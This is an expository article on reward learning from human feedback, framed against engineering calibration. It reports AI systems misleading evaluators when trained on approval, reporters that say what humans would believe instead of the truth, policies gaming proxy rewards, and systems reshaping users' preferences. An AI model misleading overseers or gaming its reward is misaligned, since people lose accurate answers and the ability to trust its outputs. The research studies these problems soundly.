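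Several checks support this interpretation. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, even though the evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models became more correct and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward was the cause rather than the training method.

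The rates come from models with seven billion parameters that are now several generations old, so they don't describe current models. The researchers also did not vary the evaluators' skill, and people with more time or better tools might catch more of the errors.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that reward models often outperform non-expert raters. A model can outperform the raters it imitates if their errors are independent. For example, if each rater picks the right one of two answers 70 per cent of the time, a network that learns which answer most raters prefer will pick the right one every time. But averaging doesn't remove an error that most raters share, such as trusting an invented statistic. Expert raters might avoid some shared errors, but the same review describes experts who can judge long answers as notoriously hard to hire.

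### Reporting the truth or predicting the human's answer

A reward model also differs from an emulator of a weld in that it may contain the information the raters lack. Developers usually build it from a large language model, which may represent an answer as false while predicting that people will like it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a network to report such information.

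"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, but two very different reporters would do well on these cases. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

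If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator because it reproduces them. Suppose people mislabel one video in a hundred, always because a thief left a convincing replica. The direct translator then matches 99 per cent of the labels and the human simulator matches all of them. More labels of the same kind would make the simulator's advantage clearer.

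One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this can fail when a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers then vary with the state but give no information about what really happened.

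These worst-case arguments show that a training method could fail, but not how often it would. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that the difficulty arises in practice. They tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. The probe may have missed the information, or the model may have been too small to represent its own errors.

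### What raters are for

Which reading a developer should want depends on why anyone is consulting the raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. In extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. In evidence, raters help to establish something independent of the designers, either a fact or what a community believes and prefers. In authority, raters have the standing to decide, as representatives of the public, and designers have reason to comply even if they disagree. The roles call for different readings:

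| Role | Example | What counts as an error | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | How excited the model's tone should be | A verdict the designers would not give | Emulator, of the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether a dose of medicine is right | A false verdict, however many raters share it | Parameter |
| Evidence about a community | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive | A verdict that misrepresents the community | Emulator, if the raters are representative |
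| Authority | Whether to say who won a disputed election | A departure from what the raters decided | Emulator |

The examples and roles are Coyne's, and the last two columns follow from his definitions. In extension, the raters are themselves emulators, and a network that copied their misunderstandings of the designers would be wrong. The match with the emulator reading is also looser if the designers want the model to be factually right. Coyne allows for this and says the designers should then choose raters who are good at recognising the facts.

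The right check depends on the raters' role. If raters extend the designers' judgement, it makes sense to compare their verdicts with the designers' own. If they are all trying to establish one fact, agreement among them is a useful sign that they are right, though raters who share a bias will also agree. If they represent a divided community, their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. A majority label would discard that information, and Coyne recommends recording the percentages.

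Existing projects have sometimes mixed the two roles. The researchers who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and selected raters by agreement with their own verdicts, which is extension. But they also told raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard. Coyne argues that, given instructions like these, some raters guess at company policy while others apply their own judgement or report what they think most people believe. A reward model trained on their ratings emulates this mixture, which may not match anyone's considered view.

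Coyne's remedy is to collect separate judgements for separate qualities. Even helpfulness combines correctness, for which raters' judgements are evidence, with qualities such as length, for which there may be no standard beyond raters' preferences. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. But it would let a developer correct raters' errors about doses without also overriding their taste in tone.

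### Where the judgement is the standard

Emulating people's judgements is enough when there is nothing behind them to infer. Suppose a company wants to know which of two greetings its customers like better, and 70 per cent choose the plainer one. A network that predicts 70 per cent has learned the answer. There would be no reason to split the customers' log-odds into a reward r and a bias b, because b measures a departure from a standard, and the only standard here is what customers like. It doesn't matter much whether they already had the preference or constructed it when asked.

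A developer can also test an emulator by collecting new judgements and counting how many it predicted. An estimate of r depends on normative assumptions that these data cannot test, and a developer who gets those assumptions wrong may subtract something that people had good reason to value. For matters of taste, it is therefore safer and more honest to treat the reward model as an emulator.

The defence fails if the judgement rests on a belief that could be false. A patient may like a confident tone because they take it as a sign that the dose is right. The rater in the software example preferred a short log to an openly reported failure only because the run with the short log might have had no failure to hide. Raters who withdraw a verdict once they learn what they missed were not treating that verdict as the standard.

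Authority is a separate problem. A representative panel may be entitled to decide how a language model handles a disputed election, but it votes on a limited number of answers. Nobody with authority has decided anything about the prompts the panel never saw, and for those the reward model only predicts how the panel would have voted. Coyne bases the raters' authority on who they are, and a prediction does not gain that authority merely by being accurate.

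## Raters who change, act strategically or are influenced by the system

Calibration usually assumes that measuring a system does not change how it responds. The contact resistance in a weld stays the same whatever estimate the engineer computes and whatever load and current the factory then adopts. Fitting a reward to comparisons relies on the same assumption about people, but people can violate it in several ways. Their standards may drift while the developer collects data, or differ from person to person even though the developer fits a single reward. They may choose answers to steer the result. The finished system may also change what they want.

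### Several people, one reward

Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as heterogeneous across raters, but the standard method fits a single reward function to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which function results. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the date or the instructions the rater received.

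In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and its users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users come from richer families, and reading about the grant lowers their reward by 1 unit each. For the other 20 per cent, it raises the reward by 20. Mentioning the grant therefore raises the average reward by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But if everyone picks the answer they like better, 80 per cent pick the one without the grant, and a reward fitted to the pooled choices scores that answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

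If the information were worth only 2 to the poorer students, the comparisons would be exactly the same, but its average value would be −0.4, so leaving it out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with hidden context, no method can always recover even the order of the average rewards from unlimited comparisons.

Because people's choices are partly random, the pooled share contains a little of this information. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability of 1, 41.5 per cent choose the answer with the grant when it is worth 20 to the poorer students, and 39.1 per cent choose it when it is worth 2. A tenfold change in the benefit moves the pooled share by less than three percentage points.

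An engineer who unknowingly pools welds from two machines does better than someone who pools choices from different raters. Least squares fits the average nugget size, so a large effect on a few welds still influences the fit in proportion to its size. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that regression would also recover the average reward if raters could report their rewards as numbers. However, all the raters would have to use the same scale, and nobody can check that from their choices.

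With more than two answers, the pooled reward ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats another answer. This holds if developers compare all pairs equally often. At the best fit without a penalty on large rewards, each answer's average predicted win rate then equals its observed one, and an answer with a higher reward always has a higher average predicted win rate.

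Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Pooled reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

B comes first, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have come first, with a lead of 0.41. B may still be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the pooled reward doesn't match either group's reward, and how it ranks A and B depends on which other answers the developer included.

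Pooling can also be harmless. Suppose people's deviations from each answer's average reward are independent between answers and have the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild further condition, the pooled reward then ranks answers by their average reward. In the Pell Grant example, the distributions differ because people disagree much more about one answer than about the other.

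The researchers also studied a real dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one for 52.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 per cent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for the model trained on both.

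Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each answer. A wide distribution indicates that something outside the data affects how people judge the answer. In one version, the answer itself explained 89 per cent of the variance in reward for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The model's output therefore reflected the mixing of the two datasets, although the model had no information about which instructions each rater had followed.

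When answers were compared by average reward, another version of the model did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one, scoring the harmful answer higher for 32.1 per cent of prompts. Comparing answers by the lowest 1 per cent of each reward distribution instead cut this to 13.4 per cent and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged. This caution works against harmful answers, but it would not help the poorer students. Even with the true distribution of rewards, the worst case for mentioning the grant is a mildly annoyed rich student, so a cautious system would leave it out.

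When raters' preferences drift, the date is a hidden context variable. Suppose 80 per cent of raters choose A over B in January and 40 per cent do in December, with the same number of comparisons each month. The pooled share is 60 per cent, which gives A a lead of 0.41, although by December B leads by the same amount. Drift has a direction, unlike the scatter in one person's repeated answers, so averaging more data from the same period does not remove it.

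If raters' judgements change over time, the developer can use a standard statistical method, replacing r with a separate reward rₜ for each month and using a prior under which it changes gradually. This would show how the judgements changed but not why. The raters may have changed their values or learned which verdicts their employer approves of. As with a constant bias, the developer has to make an assumption to decide how much of the change to include in the reward.

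### Raters who want to sway the result

When a developer averages people's reports, a rater who knows this can gain by exaggerating. Suppose nine raters say the ideal answer has 100 words, while a tenth wants 200. If she reports this honestly, the average is 110, but she can raise it to 200 by claiming to want 1,100 words.

A rater comparing two answers has no score to inflate, but she can choose her favourite more consistently than she would if she answered honestly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analysed this strategy for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the developer pools the choices without identifying who made them, and that the deployed model picks between answers with the fitted probabilities.

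Suppose two raters supply equally many comparisons of answers A and B. One has a reward gap of 1 in favour of A, and the other has a gap of 1 in favour of B. If both are honest, they choose A 73 and 27 per cent of the time respectively, so the deployed model gives A half the time. If the first rater acts as though her gap were 2 while the other stays honest, the model gives A 57.5 per cent of the time, and if she acts as though it were 5, 63.1 per cent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater in this setting always gains by scaling up her report, so no best report exists.

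That conclusion depends on describing a report as a finite reward gap. A real rater can click A every time, which corresponds to an infinite gap and gives her the maximum, 63.4 per cent. The lie is also mild, because she never picks an answer she likes less.

If all raters choose this way, the pooled percentages show only how many people are on each side. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the procedure is then strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. But the percentages no longer reflect how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, the model would mention the grant in one conversation out of five, for an average benefit of 0.64. Always mentioning it would give 3.2.

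Honesty also stops being the best strategy for raters if the developer optimises harder. With a small penalty weight τ, the language model gives the answer with the highest pooled reward almost every time. In the example with three answers, that answer is B, although 60 per cent of raters prefer A. If more than a third of those raters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops below 60 per cent and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport.

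Recording who made each comparison doesn't solve the problem. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who estimates a reward for each rater and then maximises the average. In their example, each answer has two features, which we can think of as detail and humour. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about humour. Answer A has half a unit of each, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no humour.

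If both raters are honest, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer chooses A. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes detail, her reported reward for A falls to zero. This lowers A's total to 0.5, so the developer chooses B. Her actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the group's reward. In their example, she reports a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, about a feature that nobody actually cares about, and gains almost nothing from doing so. Rescaling all raters' rewards to the same size would prevent this example, but would again ignore how strongly people feel.

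No strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which any strategyproof voting rule either always follows the same voter or only ever chooses between the same two options. If the rule follows one of five raters, it may choose an answer worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, even though another answer is worth almost 1 to all five. Choosing between such rules at random doesn't improve the guarantee.

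This bound covers the worst possible preferences, so extra assumptions can improve on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using medians. If the developer takes the median of the ten ideal lengths, the answer stays at 100 words whether the tenth rater says 200 or 1,100. Their method estimates each rater's weight for every feature and takes the median weight, with an allowance for uncertainty. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. Because the weights are estimated, a rater could still gain roughly √(d/n), multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater.

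The method requires that a policy can vary each feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for text, where adding detail usually adds length. The method also needs a lot of data. The bound on the loss from using medians contains the terms √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of raters, k, doubles, the number of comparisons each rater makes, n, must quadruple to keep the second term constant.

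Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much total reward a strategyproof rule would lose, using people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers, the last from 2,387 raters. A rule that in effect follows a randomly chosen person on each question lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total reward in all four datasets. In theory the loss can be almost total when a small group has a strong preference and a large majority has a weak opposite one, but they did not find this pattern in the data.

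These results all show what raters could gain by misreporting. Neither group of researchers observed raters doing so, and the calculations with real preferences treat people's choices as sincere. A contractor who never uses the product, and doesn't know how the developer combines reports, probably has little reason to steer the product. They have more to gain from giving the judgments their employer seems to want, which would also distort the reward but needs a different remedy. Volunteers who rate a public chatbot's answers about a political dispute have a clearer motive to exaggerate.

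### People whom the system changes

A system can change a rater's standards, which is different from deceiving her into misjudging an answer by the standards she already has. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model such changes in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the reward function depend on a person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

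In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first dislikes this content, and showing it has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each further showing has a reward of 100. If the system shows him conspiracies for ten rounds, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Reward used for each round | Total over ten rounds |
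|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the time | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 |

The target therefore depends on the policy. If the system never shows Bob conspiracies, he continues to dislike them, and not showing them is the best policy by his reward. If it always shows them, he comes to want them, and showing them becomes the best policy. A developer who collects new comparisons after deployment could find that Bob is satisfied in either case, so retraining on his current preferences wouldn't necessarily correct the policy.

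Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to scoring by Bob's reward at the time. They liken standard reward learning for language models to scoring by his reward at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it. This last comparison is loose, since a rater who reads two short answers has far less chance to change than someone who uses a system for months.

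A system scored by Bob's initial reward gains nothing by making him easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward, the system will keep him one, and will bring him back if he loses interest. Scoring by the initial reward can also make people unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximises his initial reward will push him to become a poet and remain one.

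Making the system short-sighted does not always help either. Influencing Bob brings more reward only from the third round, so a system that considers one or two rounds has no incentive to start. Clickbait, by contrast, brings more reward now but erodes the user's trust, so a system will choose it only if it looks just one step ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system. In Bob's case, this rules out turning him into a conspiracy theorist, but it also rules out everything else except leaving him alone. The other objectives can permit influence that seems objectionable or prevent changes that people would welcome.

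Whether an influence is acceptable depends on more than the rewards. Bob's rewards of −100 and then 100 could equally describe someone who dreads running at first and comes to love it, and in that case many people would want the system to encourage him. The researchers invented these examples to show what an objective would favour, but did not measure how much real systems change people's preferences.

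### Epidemics, economies and the Lucas critique

Physical systems, like people, can change when someone measures them, so this alone does not distinguish calibration from reward learning. Every test weld wears the electrodes a little, which gradually alters their contact with the metal. An engineer can allow for this by making contact resistance in the simulator depend on the number of welds so far.

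Scientists also calibrate models of people who react to events. During an epidemic, many people see fewer friends when they hear that deaths are rising. A modeller can write the contact rate as c/(1 + kD), where D is the number of recent deaths, and estimate both the normal rate c and the strength of the reaction k. A model with a constant contact rate would make poor forecasts, but modelling behaviour better would fix this.

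Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after an argument Robert Lucas published in 1976. Governments were using statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the relationships in such models partly reflect how people responded to the old policies, so a new policy may change those relationships.

The standard example is inflation. Suppose unemployment falls by half a point for every point that inflation exceeds people's expectations. People expect 2 per cent, and in years when inflation reaches 3 per cent, unemployment is half a point lower. A model fitted to those years predicts that raising inflation to 6 per cent will cut unemployment by two points. But once people expect 6 per cent, they adjust wages and prices, and unemployment returns to its original level.

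Economists usually respond by looking for parameters that a policy doesn't change, typically people's preferences and the available technology, and deriving behaviour from those. They can treat strategic behaviour similarly. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, people bid less than the item is worth to them. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, theory predicts that each bids half of her value, so an economist who sees a bid of 40 can infer a value of 80.

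A developer could try the same with strategic raters by including their incentives in the choice model. The auction calculation works because each value leads to a different bid. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, everyone who prefers A has a reason to choose it every time, whether the true gap between the answers is 0.1 or 10. Even a perfect model of the raters' strategy would then recover only which answer they prefer.

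Influence on preferences is harder to fit into this approach. Lucas's remedy assumes that preferences are stable, so economists can use them to predict how behaviour will change. Bob's preferences themselves change, so a developer would have to look for something more stable underneath them, such as a rule for how his experiences alter what he wants. The developer could perhaps estimate this rule in the same way that modellers estimate how people react to deaths in an epidemic.

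But knowing the rule wouldn't settle what the system should do. An epidemic modeller can discover that people react strongly to news of deaths without changing the goal of reducing deaths, whereas in reward learning the estimated parameter is itself the goal. An accurate model of Bob would predict his preferences under each policy, and a system that maximises whatever reward he has at the time could use those predictions to plan his conversion. The developer still has to choose whose reward counts. Economists face the same choice if they judge advertising by how satisfied people are with their purchases, since the advertising may have created the desires that those purchases satisfy.

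## Predicting with a calibrated simulator and optimising a learned reward

A reward model fitted to raters' choices would contain errors even if the raters were honest, agreed with one another and never changed, because developers can collect only a limited number of comparisons. The harm such errors do depends on how the model is used. Engineers often calibrate a simulator to predict what will happen at inputs that someone else has chosen, and errors in different directions then partly cancel. Training a language model, by contrast, makes it favour those of its own answers that score highly, so it moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds of answer that no rater ever compared.

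### The best of a thousand answers

Let v be an answer's true reward and e the reward model's error, so that the model scores the answer v + e. Suppose v and e are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The model then picks the better of two answers 75 per cent of the time. Because the errors average zero, someone who uses the model to predict the average true reward of 1,000 randomly drawn answers will typically be wrong by only about 0.03.

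Suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Since v and e have the same distribution, each contributes half of this on average. The chosen answer is therefore worth about 2.3 on average, and its score is too high by the same amount. With a perfect reward model, the chosen answer would be worth 3.24 on average.

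Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If v and e are independent and normal with mean zero, an answer with score s has an expected true reward of

s · Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

Under these assumptions, a larger error reduces the gain but never turns it into a loss, and searching through more answers always helps. The best of a million answers has a score of 6.9 and a true value of 3.4. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every answer does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

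### Errors with heavy tails

The results change if extreme errors are more common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Suppose e follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which that probability falls roughly as the inverse cube of the threshold. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers typically scores about 12, but an answer with that score is worth only about 0.3. The highest-scoring of a million typically scores about 117, and an answer with that score is worth about 0.03. Scores this high nearly always come from an extreme error, so they provide almost no information about v.

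Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward of answers that score above a threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

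Light-tailed errors can also remove most of the gain if they depend on the true reward. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The reward model is then unbiased at every level of true reward, but only mediocre answers can get very high scores. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has a true reward of about 0.4. The paper gives the limit under unlimited search as 0. It is actually 1, because the better mediocre answers keep an advantage, but with either limit the search misses the excellent answers.

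### Bias that redirects the search

When a reward has a systematic error, an optimiser can increase the reward without serving the true goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal is to keep total commuting time low, but the reward is average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when the cars drive as people normally do. The optimised cars, however, blocked the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely while other cars waited on the ramps indefinitely. The true reward became about 25 times as negative as under the original policy.

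The same can happen with text even when the reward model looks good on ordinary answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy gives each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the third 2 per cent. The reward is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward. Reward and true value still have a correlation of 0.82 under the reference policy because the third answer is so rare.

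Reducing the penalty weight τ makes the policy optimise harder:

| Policy | Share of worst answer | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| τ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| τ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| τ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, optimisation mainly replaces the second answer with the first, which is a real improvement. Later it replaces the first with the third. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the average would see no sign of a problem.

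### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation with people would require a very large number of human labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of the humans. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

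The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero when d is 5. Halving β would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

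Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

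Independent normal error cannot make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

The gold model is convenient, but with it the experiment measures only how far a small reward model departs from a large one, not any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. The two models may also share errors because they have the same architecture, and the experiment would not detect those errors.

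### What newer measurements add

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and found the number of answers at which the gold score peaked. The peak gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A straight line in log M explained almost as much, 99.0 per cent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

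They also prove a ceiling. If true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data part of this ceiling by only 37 per cent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They have not yet tested this with human preferences, or by training a policy instead of selecting and reweighting sampled answers.

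Overoptimisation also occurs with newer kinds of reward, such as those based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on medical questions unlike those in training peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the score on the training rubric kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

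The optimiser also does not have to change a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case where someone optimised a prompt. One edit imitated the wording of reference explanations. This raised the model's score for matching those explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

This rise and fall does not always occur, however. The same paper cites a theoretical analysis in which an imperfect reward can also produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracks gold scores for five sizes of reward model and does not claim steady improvement across steps or sizes. A developer therefore cannot assume that Gao and colleagues' curves show where a new system will peak.

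### What a KL penalty limits

A policy with a KL divergence of K can shift the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the quantity's standard deviation. Aouad and colleagues use this bound for the true reward, but it also applies to the error. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of log 1,000 − 0.999, or 5.9, so an error with a standard deviation of 1 can average at most 3.4. In the example with normal errors, it averaged 2.3.

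The penalty gives no such protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the error exceeds any threshold c above 1 with probability 1/c³. If a policy gives answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before, the average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, the average still rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. The true reward hardly changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before. With normal errors, the average score could shift by at most 0.55 and 0.02 at these two divergences.

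Kwa and colleagues checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They examined two open models and used the larger, which has 7 billion parameters, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and the models are old. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores came from errors that depend on the true reward.

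A KL penalty cannot prevent that kind of fall, because it limits how far the policy moves, not in which direction. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though they warn this result may be sensitive to the training settings. KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing different methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation.

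### When a correlated reward is safe to optimise

Laidlaw and colleagues ask what makes a reward model good enough to optimise at all. Their condition is that its scores have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under the reference policy. They then prove that for any policy that gives only answers the reference policy could give,

true gain / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [ score gain / σ̂ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

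Both gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the score under that policy. The χ² divergence is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 over the new policy's answers. In the example with three answers, ρ is 0.82. At τ = 0.1 the formula guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.058, and the actual gain is 0.075. At τ = 0.02 it allows a loss of up to 0.30, and the actual loss is 0.27.

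The χ² divergence penalises rare answers much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a policy raises the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the χ² divergence is 100. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ². In their language model experiment, which again used a larger reward model as the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37, and optimising without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs with KL.

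The standard penalty for departing from the reference policy compares the probabilities of each action, so it can miss the effect of small changes that build up over many steps. In a simulator where a policy controls a diabetic patient's insulin, a reward that counted the cost of insulin led the policy to give slightly less each time. Each action stayed close to the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in how often the policy reached each state and took each action there worked much better. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives single answers, but differ for an agent that takes many steps.

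To use the guarantee, a developer needs to know ρ. New ratings of the reference policy's answers can help estimate how well the reward model agrees with raters. But if the raters share a bias, the guarantee covers only their approval.

### How engineers optimise on an imperfect simulator

Engineers face the same problem whenever they use a fast simulator to choose a design. The best design often lies outside the region with data, where estimating the discrepancy does not improve predictions, as Woody, Ghaffari and Hund note in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019).

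An engineer calibrates the frictionless simulator of the machine that loses work to friction, using efforts up to 4, and gets an efficiency of 0.565. Each unit of work earns 1, and an effort of x costs 0.05x². In the simulator, profit peaks at 1.60 with an effort of 5.65, but the real machine makes a profit of only 1.27 at that effort. The real machine's profit peaks at 1.38, with an effort of 4.38.

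Measuring the real machine at the proposed optimum, an effort of 5.65, corrects the error. The discrepancy there is −0.33, compared with −0.09 at an effort of 4, and a straight line through these points has a slope of −0.143. Dividing the slope by the curvature of the profit, 0.1, moves the optimum down by 1.43 to an effort of 4.22. The real machine's profit there is 1.37, less than 0.002 below the maximum. The correction depends only on the slope of the discrepancy, because a constant error would not move the optimum.

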